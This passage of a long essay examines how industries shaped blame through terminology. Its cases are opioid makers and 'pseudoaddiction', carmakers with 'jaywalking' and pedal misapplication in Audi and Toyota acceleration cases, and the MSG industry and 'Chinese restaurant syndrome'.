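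Eventually the term spread without the help of salespeople. Gupta and colleagues traced 15 scientific articles, including the 1989 case report, through 3,666 industry documents. They found the articles in sales training and company-funded courses for doctors, but also in material from non-industry organisations. In 2014, for example, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people recommended ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder, citing the 1989 paper. Checking for untreated pain first is sensible, but the network's members had no validated way to rule out pseudoaddiction.

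Gupta and colleagues did not have the documents from Purdue's settlement and did not measure whether any of this material changed what doctors prescribed.

### Opiophobia, breakthrough pain and dependence

Kaspari and colleagues describe pseudoaddiction, "opiophobia" and "breakthrough pain" as terms that the industry "generated or redefined" to promote opioids. "Generated" is wrong for pseudoaddiction and doubtful for breakthrough pain, which means a flare of pain despite regular medication. Weissman and Haddox were already using "breakthrough pain" in 1989, as if doctors would know it.

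Opiophobia is an exaggerated fear of opioids. According to the record of a Janssen advisory board meeting in 2001, held after news reports about OxyContin abuse, "opiophobia has increased". Gac and colleagues report that the doctors on the board unanimously said no when asked whether to discuss the abuse potential of Janssen's fentanyl patch. Company-funded seminars urged doctors to "overcome their opiophobia", according to *Pills and the damage done*.

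Exaggerated fear of opioids does exist. *A systematic review of palliative care knowledge, attitudes, and practices* cites a Saudi study in which 89.6% of nursing students thought that therapeutic morphine always leads to addiction. *Opioid use in Latin America* lists opiophobia among the barriers to pain relief worldwide, and also calls for action on industry influence over medical education. But the word "opiophobia" implies that the fear is irrational, and whether that was true for American doctors prescribing OxyContin in 2001 was in dispute.

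The distinction between dependence and addiction is sounder. A dependent patient has withdrawal symptoms when the drug stops, while an addicted one uses it compulsively despite harm. Doctors still distinguish them, for example in *Destigmatizing addiction language* (2024), a guide for clinicians. Kolodny and Bohler, in *The Opioid Industryʼs Legacy*, accept that the two differ but argue that companies exaggerated the difference, since withdrawal is one of the main reasons people keep taking opioids. They give the example of definitions that three medical societies issued in 2001 with industry funding. A later paper on such definitions, by Schnoll, Heit, Gilson and three co-authors, lists Schnoll as working in Purdue's health policy department.

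This distinction may have affected official statistics. For years the US government's main survey of drug use did not assess patients for opioid use disorder, the current diagnosis for opioid addiction, if they took their opioids as prescribed. Once it did, the estimated number of people with prescription opioid use disorder rose to 5 million, more than triple the 2019 figure. Of these, 62% were not misusing their drugs.

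Kolodny and Bohler, who have both earned fees from litigation against the industry, attribute the omission to the industry's message that such patients rarely become addicted, but they do not show how the survey's designers made the decision. The new estimate may also be too high, because one of the most common symptoms among these patients was a craving or strong urge to use opioids, which a patient with undertreated pain might well report too.

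*The Commercial Construction of Knowledge*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the industry's categories also shifted blame. The industry presented dependence as a rare side effect rather than a predictable result of long exposure to a drug, which doctors could prevent by prescribing less. It attributed abuse to "addicts" whom doctors could identify and exclude from treatment.

### The case for the concept

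The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in *Against Against Pseudoaddiction* (2019) that pseudoaddiction is obviously real. Doctors treat requesting a higher dose, asking for a drug by name or taking extra pills as possible signs of addiction, but people also do these things when they need a medicine. Alexander describes a diabetic who ran out of insulin and had to threaten his doctor with a lawsuit to get more. Insulin isn't addictive, so his behaviour could not have been a sign of addiction.

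His other cases show the harm a mistaken diagnosis can do. One surgical patient received a painkiller every six hours, but each dose worked for only four. When she said after a dose wore off that she wished she were dead, the surgeon sent for a psychiatrist but refused to shorten the interval. A 70-year-old former miner had taken opioids for 30 years after an injury. A hospital treating him for an infection failed to give him his usual drugs, misread his angry demands as a sign of addiction and told his other doctors to stop prescribing the drugs. When he ran out of pills, he shot himself in the chest. He survived and later did well on his old dose.

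Alexander changed or merged details to protect his patients, and his handful of cases can show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are. He considers it a category error to demand a controlled study, like demanding one to prove that ennui exists. He also draws the opposite conclusion from Greene and Chambers's counts, because 202 of the 224 papers, and eight of the twelve supporting ones, disclosed no company money. Walther Global Palliative Care adds that misuse of a concept does not make it invalid.

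These arguments show that undertreated pain can make people behave as if they were addicted. Greene and Chambers do not really dispute this, and Alexander is right that critics who call the whole idea fictitious go too far. But doctors should also be able to use a diagnosis to identify which patients have the condition and what will help them. Both uses need testing when the treatment is a larger dose of an addictive drug.

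The opposite mistake can also be fatal. *Prescription Drug Dependence and Evolving Beliefs About Chronic Pain Management* (2006) describes a woman whose addiction to prescription drugs lasted more than three decades, put her in hospital over 20 times and ended in her death. By 2011 even some supporters of the concept had become more cautious. Steven Passik and two colleagues, in a paper quoted by Greene and Chambers, wrote that use of the term had "expanded beyond the scope initially intended", and had come to think that a higher dose was often not the best way to reduce pain.

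Greene and Chambers would drop the word "pseudoaddiction" and describe patients as having pain, opioid addiction or, very often, both. Alexander wants to keep some word for cases in which doctors mistake distress for addiction. One of his readers suggested "insufficient dosage", but Alexander replied that this would not cover patients such as those who stockpile pills because they fear running out. The phrase also implies that the remedy is a higher dose, so it would have suited the companies at least as well as "pseudoaddiction" did.

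The argument matters most for people who already take opioids. *The burden of acute pain in the U.S* recounts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued guidelines in 2016 in response to rising harm from opioids. Many doctors cut back on prescribing them, and *Constructing Opioid Legitimacy* (2025) notes that North Americans with chronic pain now have less access to the drugs. In 2019 the FDA warned that some patients had gone through withdrawal, had uncontrolled pain or died by suicide after their doctors suddenly stopped or sharply reduced their opioids. The CDC's revised 2022 guideline advises doctors not to stop opioids abruptly unless the patient's life is in danger.

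Lynn Webster, a Utah doctor, defended pseudoaddiction in court and testified that many doctors are now afraid to prescribe opioids, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Utah doctor defends concept of 'pseudoaddiction'* reports. Webster had been a key opinion leader for the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, according to Gupta and colleagues. On the other side, Kolodny and Bohler argue that many of the patients whom the press portrays as victims of prescribing cuts had not been doing well on opioids, and that millions have an opioid use disorder. But they too warn that many doctors underestimate how hard it is to stop, and that patients may face severe withdrawal or turn to the black market. Long-term opioid patients face these risks whether they are diagnosed with pain, dependence or addiction.

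## Cars: “jaywalking” and “driver error”

Like the opioid companies that blamed the abuse of their drugs on "addicts", the car industry has blamed people rather than its product, most notably in two disputes over American road safety. In the 1920s, motor clubs, car dealers and manufacturers promoted "jaywalker", an insult for people who crossed the street wherever they liked. In the 1980s, when drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, carmakers said the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The jaywalking dispute was largely about who had a right to the street, which accident figures alone could not settle. Whether a driver had pressed the wrong pedal was a question of fact, and the carmakers appear to have been right in most of the unexplained cases.

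### The word before the motor clubs

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. In *Street Rivals*, a history of the word, Norton (2007) found seven uses from 1909 to 1916, all earlier than the first one in the Oxford English Dictionary. The earliest came from the Midwest. In a 1911 Kansas City cartoon, the jaywalkers are mainly a nuisance to other pedestrians, and the few cars are at the edge of the picture.

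Drivers were also using the word by 1909, when the Chicago Tribune reported chauffeurs' complaint that their "joy riding" would harm nobody if there were less jaywalking. Pedestrians called reckless motorists "joy riders". By the mid-1910s, police commonly used "jaywalker". When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

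The Times objected because crossing in the middle of a block was normal. Most city people regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, and children played there. Judges mostly agreed, and juries tended to make the motorist pay. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by 1923 cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, three quarters of them pedestrians. Most people thought the obvious solution was to restrict cars.

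### The Cincinnati vote and the news service

Cars were killing more than 100 people a year in Cincinnati, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. In 1923, 42,000 residents, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests ran a large, well-funded campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Even so, police chiefs favoured governors by 318 to 161 in a 1926 survey, though they suggested a higher limit, about 35 miles per hour on average.

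A speed governor would have taken away much of what made a car worth buying. Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote, more than anything else, taught the industry that it had to change people's ideas about what streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had reached that conclusion earlier. In 1920 he warned that publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars, and asked for less attention to speeders and more to "Jay Walkers". In 1923 his club began buying newspaper space to say that reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people.

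In 1924, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms on which reporters recorded the details of each accident. The chamber collected the forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent its statistics back to the papers with suggestions for preventing accidents. Before the first form came back, George Graham, the manufacturer in charge of the plan, said that in most accidents "the fault is with the pedestrian".

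In November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected this was "a smoke screen" for the industry's shortcomings. Norton searched five major newspapers and found 119 articles that used the word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. The timing is consistent with the news service having contributed to the increase, but the Chicago Motor Club's advertisements and safety campaigns in many cities were spreading the word in the same period, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Researchers have since run experiments on how the wording of crash reports affects blame, but nobody did so at the time.

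The percentages also depended on a judgment about what streets were for. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour hits a man crossing in the middle of a block. The accident would not have happened if he had waited at the corner, and it probably would not have happened if the car had been travelling at ten miles per hour. A statistician who has to record one cause will choose whichever behaviour seems out of place. In 1910 this was usually the car's speed, but the industry succeeded in making people see the man's crossing as out of place instead.

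### The Los Angeles ordinance

Rules alone did not keep pedestrians out of the road. When police in Kansas City tried to enforce them, some women hit the officers with parasols. The Automobile Club of Southern California put up signs in Los Angeles saying that "jay walking" was prohibited, although the term was not in the city's traffic code. Most people ignored the signs.

In 1924 the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private coalition dominated by car interests, hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a new ordinance. McClintock argued that the old rule giving everyone equal rights in the roadway "must give way" to modern transportation. His ordinance took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians on downtown streets to cross at crosswalks and obey signals, and it set fines for jaywalkers. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian could raise a hand to stop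 traffic, but few people trusted drivers enough to try it.

The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it ran a publicity campaign on every local radio station. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that passers-by would stare. E. B. Lefferts, who led the campaign, considered ridicule "far more effective" than any other method. Ridicule also kept cases away from judges who might have ruled that pedestrians still had their old rights. The one remedy the club proposed that did not depend on pedestrians' behaviour was a bond issue for tunnels under roads near schools, which voters approved. Lefferts noted that the tunnels also sped up traffic. By the late 1920s other cities were copying the Los Angeles methods, with help from car interests working through the US Department of Commerce.

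Washington kept its rule against jaywalking after it dropped the word. Its traffic director, M. O. Eldridge, came from the American Automobile Association and gave "jaywalker" an official definition in 1925. While he was on holiday, his deputy told the press that it was wrong to ridicule pedestrians. Eldridge stopped using the word officially but ordered the police to arrest offenders, and they soon arrested 83.

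### What the popular version leaves out

History News Network describes the crime of jaywalking as the result of "an aggressive, forgotten 1920s campaign" by auto groups and manufacturers. This is close to what Norton documents, but popular retellings often go further. Bunk's *Peter Norton* page includes the headline "The Invention of 'Jaywalking'". Another item there dates the first arrests to 1912, in Kansas City, and attributes the shift towards cars to "industry propaganda". But those arrests came eight years before Hayes, whom Norton regards as the first in the industry to see that it had to change the safety debate.

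Norton's evidence supports the narrower claim that the industry took up an existing regional insult, spread it and helped to fix its meaning. Motor clubs, dealers and a taxi company did much of this work, and manufacturers joined in through their trade association. Many of the people who taught the word to the public did not sell cars. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, for example, a safety council had Boy Scouts hand out cards telling people they were jaywalking. Some police officers and reformers sincerely wanted fewer deaths. Norton concedes that favourable newspaper coverage in Los Angeles may have reflected what readers already thought.

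Two rival insults suggest that the motor industry's support helped "jaywalker" succeed. "Jay driver" appeared in print by 1915 and won the Washington Post's approval in 1923, but it had no sponsor as powerful as the industry and never caught on. Norton adds that it was not very apt, since a car made its owner look rich and modern rather than rustic. In 1922 the American Automobile Association chose "flivverboob" as the winning name for reckless drivers and paid $25 for it, but did little to promote the word, which also disappeared. "Jaywalker" had both an apt meaning and years of promotion, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It entered a standard American dictionary in 1924, with a definition that mentioned only traffic regulations.

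Some governments have recently undone part of the legal change. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people just for jaywalking. Since 2023, California has allowed such stops only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. Before that reform, police in Los Angeles ticketed tens of thousands of pedestrians a year, with fines of up to $250. In 2024, New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the signal. Supporters of these reforms argued mainly that police had enforced the old rules unequally, especially against Black pedestrians. The reforms removed penalties but did not restore the older idea of the street, because pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk must still yield to cars.

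### The Audi 5000

The Audi 5000 was a German luxury car, and about a quarter of a million were on American roads by 1987. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), 107 owners had complained to Audi by early 1982 of accidents in which the car suddenly accelerated. Audi found nothing wrong with the cars, suggested that floor mats might be catching the accelerator, and carried out the first of five recalls. In March 1986 owners and New York's attorney general held a press conference to demand a federal investigation, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *How Ford Concealed Evidence of Electronically-Caused UA and What it Means Today*.

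That November the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the owners' accounts and showed an accelerator sinking with nobody's foot on it, in a car an engineer had altered to produce the effect. Sales plunged. Time's *Autos Too Fast for Comfort* puts the alleged toll at more than 1,300 accidents, with five deaths and 441 injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates car defects, ordered a broader review in 1987. Pollard and Sussman (1989) reported the results in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*. They worked at a research centre in the same government department as NHTSA. They recruited eight outside experts, including an engine specialist, a psychologist and a garage owner who hosted a radio programme about cars. They studied ten models, read complaint files and interviewed about 20 owners by telephone.

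Pollard and Sussman began by narrowing the term "sudden acceleration". They complained that the press had popularised it so successfully that people now used it for sticking throttles, fast idling and other problems, which inflated the statistics. Their own definition covered only high-power accelerations from a standstill or very low speed, "accompanied by an apparent loss of braking effectiveness". They then searched for causes by elimination. An engine can produce high power only when the throttle is open, because it needs a lot of air, so they looked for anything that could open the throttle and leave no trace, and for anything that could make the brakes fail and then recover.

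| Possible cause | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Months of tests on Audi units with varying heat, voltage and radio interference; sparks of up to 25,000 volts on the test cars | No significant throttle opening |
| Idle-speed control | Faults found in some Audi 5000s | A surge of less than 0.3 g, for under two seconds |
| Stuck throttle | Inspections of cars and parts | Real in some cases, but usually easy to find afterwards |
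| Brake failure | Thousands of complaints | Physical evidence in only a handful |

The investigators also simulated the worst cruise-control failure they could devise in two Audis. They let each car accelerate for two seconds, then braked, and both stopped within 19 feet. So if a car with working brakes had travelled much farther, either its cruise control had not failed or its driver had not braked properly. For incidents with no sign of a mechanical fault, Pollard and Sussman called it "inescapable" that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both together. The technical term for this is pedal misapplication.

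### Evidence for the wrong pedal

Ruling out other causes is conclusive only if the list of possible causes is complete, but Pollard and Sussman had other evidence. Almost none of the incidents involved manual cars, in which the driver must coordinate both feet to set off. Complaints also fell steeply as a car's mileage rose, as one would expect if drivers were getting used to the pedals. Worn electrical parts would tend to make complaints rise with mileage.

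Pedal layout also mattered. The investigators built a device that pressed both pedals at once, like a misplaced foot, and measured how much farther it could reach towards the accelerator before the car moved. Cars with high complaint rates tended to move when the device reached about an inch farther or less, and their pedals were no more than about two and a half inches apart. But the Honda Civic had similar pedals and few complaints.

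Many drivers were certain that they had pressed the brake. Pollard and Sussman suggested that people in an emergency may remember the movement they intended rather than the one they made, especially if the two pedals feel alike. They describe three experiments in which researchers made a car surge without warning. Among 331 drivers, someone pressed the accelerator by mistake on four occasions.

The slip could be rare and still account for the Audi complaints. If 250,000 owners each started their car 1,000 times a year, 1,300 accidents in one year would be about one in every 190,000 starts. A driver could easily go a lifetime without making the mistake, and one who did make it could find that hard to believe.

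The experiments also show why "driver error" is a poor summary. Some Audis had a real fault in the idle-speed control. The brief surge it produced was too weak to explain a full-power acceleration, though it may have caused some accidents in confined spaces by itself. It could also have startled a driver into pressing the wrong pedal, in which case both the machine and the person failed. Pollard and Sussman say that every car they measured that had a high complaint rate also had pedals "conducive to pedal misapplication". The manufacturer could therefore share the blame, but other people made the drivers sound incompetent. *Manufacturing the Audi Scare*, a 1989 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, recommended Audis to anyone who "sometimes has trouble finding the brakes".

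### The shift lock

Audi fitted many existing cars with a shift lock, which keeps an automatic car in "Park" until the driver presses the brake. From September 1986 to November 1988, complaint rates were about 60% lower for Audi 5000s with the lock than for those without. Pollard and Sussman took this as support for their explanation, because the lock makes drivers find the brake before the car can move and trains them to do it every time.

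The comparison was not an experiment. Owners who believed Audi had fixed their cars may have been less inclined to blame the cars, and complaint rates rose and fell with television coverage. The lock would also help if a machine fault opened the throttle, because the driver's foot would already be on the brake. But it would not help if the brakes had failed too, as many drivers reported. The drop in complaints is therefore good evidence against the drivers' full account, but weaker evidence about what opened the throttle.

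Critics have never accepted the 1989 conclusion. In 2000 NHTSA answered a petition accusing it of ignoring Ford's data on 2,800 incidents and ways a fault could bypass the cruise control's logic. In *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, Belt (2025) still argues that the conclusion is wrong. The most vulnerable step in Pollard and Sussman's reasoning is their explicit assumption that investigators should be able to reproduce an intermittent electronic fault in a car or a laboratory. This assumption was reasonable for the simple electronics of the early 1980s, but it became less reliable as carmakers put software between the pedal and the engine.

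The National Academies found that by then NHTSA's defect investigators were using criteria derived from the 1989 study to separate complaints that likely involved pedal misapplication from those that deserved more work. This saves effort if the criteria are right, but if they are wrong, the cases that could correct them are the least likely to be investigated thoroughly.

### Toyota's mats and pedals

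Starting in 2002, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator and the throttle in its Camry with sensors, a motor and software. On August 28, 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota reached more than 100 miles per hour near San Diego and crashed, killing a family of four. A dealer had installed a floor mat meant for another model, which trapped the accelerator.

According to the Justice Department, Toyota's own investigation in 2007 found that the design of certain models made it easier for a floor mat to trap the pedal. Toyota did not tell NHTSA about this finding, and negotiated a recall that covered 55,000 mats but no cars. An employee noted that a recall of the pedal assembly could have cost more than $100 million.

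After the crash Toyota recalled eight models and assured customers that it had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration. The phrase implied a single cause. Toyota's engineers knew that other models, including the Corolla, were just as prone to trapped pedals, and they knew about the "sticky pedal", an accelerator that could stay partly pressed because of the plastic inside it. The company had already changed the part in Europe, but it cancelled the same change in the United States and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out.

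Toyota eventually recalled nearly eight million vehicles for the two defects. In March 2014 it admitted misleading the public and agreed to pay $1.2 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. The judge who approved the deal called the case a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct", the Associated Press (2014) reported.

### What investigators found in the electronics

None of these admissions concerned the electronics, which Congress had asked about in 2010. NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers, who had full access to the design and source code. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes how they analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, simulated faults and subjected six complainants' cars to strong electromagnetic interference.

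The engineers found no electronic fault that explained the large, sudden accelerations, but identified two ways the electronics could theoretically cause one. In the first, two separate electrical faults would together imitate a signal from the pedal. The engineers found one of these faults in a complainant's car, where a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows from tin plating, had connected two signal wires. In the second, a software malfunction would open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it, but they found no path in the code that would start such a malfunction.

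NASA's engineers found no proof that electronics had caused unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but wrote that this "does not mean it could not occur". Others dropped this caution when they repeated the result, and presented the failure to find a cause as a guarantee that none existed. In a U.S. Department of Transportation press release, the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Toyota, quoted in WardsAuto's *No Faulty Electronics in Toyotas*, said its system was designed and tested to ensure that such acceleration "cannot occur".

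NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) divided the incidents by speed. Most began when the car was stationary or moving slowly, and where drivers said that the brakes had not worked, the agency thought pedal misapplication was the most likely cause. Unlike Pollard and Sussman, it could use event data recorders, which many cars now carried and which store what the driver and the car were doing just before a crash. In the crashes that NHTSA inspected, the recorders indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked at the last second or not at all, except in one case of a trapped pedal. The agency thought that floor mats had probably trapped the pedal in the few long, high-speed incidents, and it did not blame drivers for those.

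Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that had long criticised the industry, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how it and NASA reached their conclusions. A lawsuit over a 2007 crash led to a second examination of the software. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry, the same model and year that NASA studied most closely, had sped up as she left an Oklahoma highway. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

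At the trial in 2013, Michael Barr, a software engineer testifying against Toyota, said a memory error could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He said the backup systems would not reliably catch this, and that the main processor's memory lacked error correction, which NASA's engineers had listed among the car's protections. Toyota answered that nobody had shown such a failure in Bookout's car, and that she had probably pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

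The verdict does not refute the NASA study. Barr showed that the software could fail, but not that it had failed on that road, and a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not. But if he was right about the memory, NASA had examined a safer car than the one Toyota sold. The Camry kept no record of what its software had been doing before a crash, as NASA's engineers had pointed out, so neither side could check directly whether the software had failed.

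### Cause and remedy

This evidence suggests that most drivers who reported a sudden surge from a standstill had pressed the wrong pedal. That does not mean the drivers should have been responsible for preventing it. People cannot choose to avoid a slip they do not notice, but a manufacturer can protect everyone who drives the car by fitting a shift lock. Similarly, when an AI company calls a harmful use of its chatbot "misuse", the term may be accurate, but the company may still be best placed to prevent that use.

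The cause of a crash limits which remedies will work. NASA's engineers favoured a brake override, which closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes, because it protects against electronic, software and mechanical failures. It does not help a driver who presses only the accelerator, so NHTSA planned research on pedal placement. The drawbacks of a remedy matter too. Pollard and Sussman warned that setting pedals farther apart might slow braking slightly, and a governor set at 25 miles per hour would have slowed every driver down. Los Angeles chose a remedy whose burden fell largely on pedestrians.

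In 2007, Toyota recalled floor mats, the immediate cause of trapped pedals. The remedy would work only if every dealer and owner kept choosing the right mat and securing it properly. Toyota's engineers also wrote a new guideline that year requiring at least 10 millimetres between a fully pressed accelerator and the floor, but the company applied it only to models due for a complete redesign. The Lexus that crashed near San Diego two years later did not meet the guideline.

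## Monosodium glutamate: an industry campaign that was right

As with pedal misapplication, the makers of monosodium glutamate (MSG) had a financial reason to deny that their product made people ill, and the evidence mostly supports them. MSG is a savoury seasoning, the sodium salt of an amino acid, glutamic acid, that also occurs in tomatoes and cheese. The name for the illness it supposedly caused, "Chinese restaurant syndrome", came from a medical journal in 1968. In 2020 Ajinomoto, a Japanese company that has made MSG since 1909, campaigned for a dictionary to change its entry for the term.

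### The letter and its headline

In April 1968 the New England Journal of Medicine printed *Chinese-Restaurant Syndrome* (Kwok, 1968), a letter from Robert Ho Man Kwok, a doctor who had moved to the United States. When he ate in Chinese restaurants, especially northern Chinese ones, the back of his neck went numb. The numbness spread to his arms and back, and he felt weak and had palpitations. The symptoms began 15 to 20 minutes after the first dish and lasted about two hours.

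Kwok and his colleagues first suspected soy sauce, but he used the same type at home without trouble. He passed on other people's suggestions of cooking wine and MSG. He gave the most space to salt, which he thought might be the main cause, with MSG perhaps making the symptoms more acute. He called the cause "obscure" and asked whether other doctors would look into it.

The journal supplied the phrase "Chinese restaurant syndrome" as the headline for Kwok's letter, according to Axios' *New campaign aims to address racist stereotypes around MSG* (2024). The phrase, which Kwok did not use in the letter, made a few people's unexplained symptoms sound like a recognised disease specific to one kind of restaurant.

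Ten doctors replied in May. Distillations' *The Rotten Science Behind the MSG Scare* (2023) recounts that no two listed the same symptoms, and that the causes they suspected included duck sauce, frozen vegetables and the strain of using chopsticks. One of the ten, the neurologist Herbert Schaumburg, wrote that he cooked with MSG at home and never had symptoms. The journal's editors ran a joking editorial with the replies, but newspapers took the syndrome seriously.

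Schaumburg soon changed his mind. In 1969 he and three colleagues gave MSG to 56 people who knew what they might be taking. All but one reacted with burning, facial pressure or chest pain. The team also gave nine people with a history of headaches three bowls of broth, one of which contained MSG, with salt to hide the taste. Only two reported headaches. The tests differed in other ways besides blinding, but the contrast suggests that expectation caused many of the reactions in the first.

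From then on, researchers mostly tested MSG rather than the meals that had made Kwok ill. Thirteen years after the letter, Gore wrote in *The Chinese Restaurant Syndrome* that even the symptoms of the illness were disputed.

### The blind trials

*The Chinese restaurant syndrome* (1986), a review, noted that 17 years of research had found no objective sign accompanying the sensations people reported. Researchers therefore had to rely on what volunteers told them, which made blinding essential. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the researchers working with them know who received MSG and who received a placebo. Blinding is harder with MSG than with most drugs because people can taste it.

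Two trials used citrus-flavoured drinks to address this problem. In *The monosodium glutamate symptom complex* (Yang, Drouin and colleagues, 1997), 61 people who considered themselves sensitive took 5 grams of MSG or a placebo on an empty stomach. Headaches were about as common after MSG (23) as after the placebo (24). The researchers then retested 36 people who had reacted to only one of the drinks. This time nine had headaches after the placebo, 11 after 1.25 grams of MSG, 16 after 2.5 grams and 18 after 5 grams.

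Geha, Beiser and colleagues tested 130 people who said they reacted to MSG, and repeatedly retested those who reacted during the study (*Multicenter, double-blind, placebo-controlled, multiple-challenge evaluation of reported reactions to monosodium glutamate*, 2000). They defined a reaction as at least two symptoms from a list of ten within two hours.

| Stage | Who took part | What they received | Result |
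|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 volunteers | 5 g of MSG and a placebo on separate days, without food | 50 reacted only to MSG, 17 only to the placebo, 19 to both |
| B | 69 of the 86 who had reacted | A placebo and increasing doses of MSG, without food | Of 37 who had reacted only to MSG in stage A, 19 did so again |
| C | 12 of those 19 | Two more comparisons of 5 g of MSG with a placebo, without food | 2 reacted only to MSG both times |
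| D | Those 2 | 5 g of MSG three times and a placebo three times, with food | Each reacted to one of the three MSG doses |

Stage A on its own would have supported the people who blamed MSG. If MSG had no effect, about as many volunteers should have reacted only to the placebo as only to MSG. Instead, the MSG-only group was larger by 33 people, a quarter of all the volunteers, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

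But someone truly sensitive should react nearly every time, and in stage B only about half did. If the 12 people in stage C also had an even chance of reacting only to MSG in each comparison, about three of them would have done so twice in a row by luck, and two did. Their symptoms also changed from one stage to the next. The trial could have missed a few consistent reactors, though, because 17 people who reacted in stage A did not complete stage B, and seven of the 19 eligible for stage C did not take part.

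The volunteers may also have recognised the MSG by its taste. *Does monosodium glutamate really cause headache?* (Obayashi and Nagamura, 2016) argues that people can tell a drink with 1.3% MSG or more from a placebo. A 200-millilitre drink with 5 grams of MSG contains 2.5%, compared with the 0.2 to 0.8% normally added to food. The European Food Safety Authority's expert panel was more satisfied that both trials had controlled for taste (*Re‐evaluation of glutamic acid (E 620), sodium glutamate (E 621)*, Mortensen, Aguilar and colleagues, 2017).

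People normally eat MSG in a meal, and Obayashi and Nagamura also reviewed six studies in which volunteers took 1.5 to 3.15 grams with food. Only one study found significantly more headaches after MSG, and only among women, six of whom had headaches after MSG broth and one after plain broth. The studies were too small to rule out a rare effect, but if MSG in food often caused headaches, they should have shown it. In one, with 52 Indonesian volunteers, three had headaches after the placebo, four after 1.5 grams of MSG and two after 3 grams.

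### What the official reviews concluded

In 1992 the FDA commissioned a review from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), an independent scientific body (FDA, *Monosodium Glutamate*, 1996). FASEB reported in 1995 that some otherwise healthy people may react to more than 3 grams of MSG under specific conditions. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Monosodium glutamate (MSG)* (2012), the reactions are short-lived and generally mild, and the condition is taking MSG without food. A typical serving of food with added MSG contains less than half a gram, so exceeding 3 grams would take the MSG from more than six servings, consumed at once and without the food. The FDA classes MSG as "generally recognized as safe".

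The food regulator for Australia and New Zealand also concluded that large doses taken without food could cause symptoms in a small number of people, and that food would probably weaken the effect. Mortensen and colleagues agreed that some people react to single doses of 3 grams or more, and wrote that nobody knows the mechanism. They also described a woman with chronic hives who had severe attacks after only 100 milligrams in two double-blind tests, which they took as some evidence that MSG may, rarely, cause hives.

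The European panel was less reassuring than the FDA about total intake. It set an acceptable daily limit of 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 grams for a 70-kilogram adult, by taking a dose that had not harmed rats and dividing it by 100. It estimated that average intake, including the glutamate naturally present in food, exceeded the limit in every age group except the elderly. It thought its estimates of intake from additives were probably too high, but still recommended that the European Commission consider revising the permitted levels.

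The industry was therefore right that the MSG in an ordinary meal does not commonly cause the symptoms Kwok described, although MSG can affect some people at some doses.

### Who paid for the evidence

The International Technical Glutamate Committee, an industry body, supported the trial by Geha and colleagues. Obayashi worked for the same industry's committee in Brussels. Someone who distrusts opioid papers because of their disclosed company funding has the same reason to distrust these.

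But the main conclusion does not depend on them. FASEB reached it under a contract with the regulator, five years before Geha and colleagues published their trial. In stage A of that trial, far more people reacted to MSG than to the placebo, a result its sponsor would not have wanted. A Danish laboratory also found that large doses without food caused headaches, which fits the reviews' conclusion about large doses. In one of its studies, eight of 14 people had headaches while taking about 9 grams a day in soda, compared with two on the placebo. The finding that people do not react consistently when retested depends more heavily on the industry-funded trial.

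The industry's interest is easier to see in how Obayashi and Nagamura interpret the trials. Their objection about taste is reasonable, but it mostly weakens results that were bad for MSG. Still, readers can check their argument against the published studies. An international classification of headaches cited five papers when it listed MSG as a cause. Obayashi and Nagamura pointed out that one was a laboratory study of rabbit arteries and two others had no statistical analysis. According to Kenney, in *Longtime MSG Chinese food controversy won’t go away*, the International Headache Society removed MSG from its list in 2018, but the timing does not show that Obayashi and Nagamura's review was the reason.

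### Ajinomoto and the dictionary

Merriam-Webster used to define Chinese restaurant syndrome as a real illness brought on by food seasoned with MSG, "especially Chinese food". On January 14, 2020, Ajinomoto launched a social media campaign against the entry, as China Daily's *'Chinese restaurant syndrome' generating a different reaction* (2020) reports. The company hired the restaurateur Eddie Huang and the television host Jeannie Mai to promote the campaign. They asked Merriam-Webster to update the entry rather than delete it.

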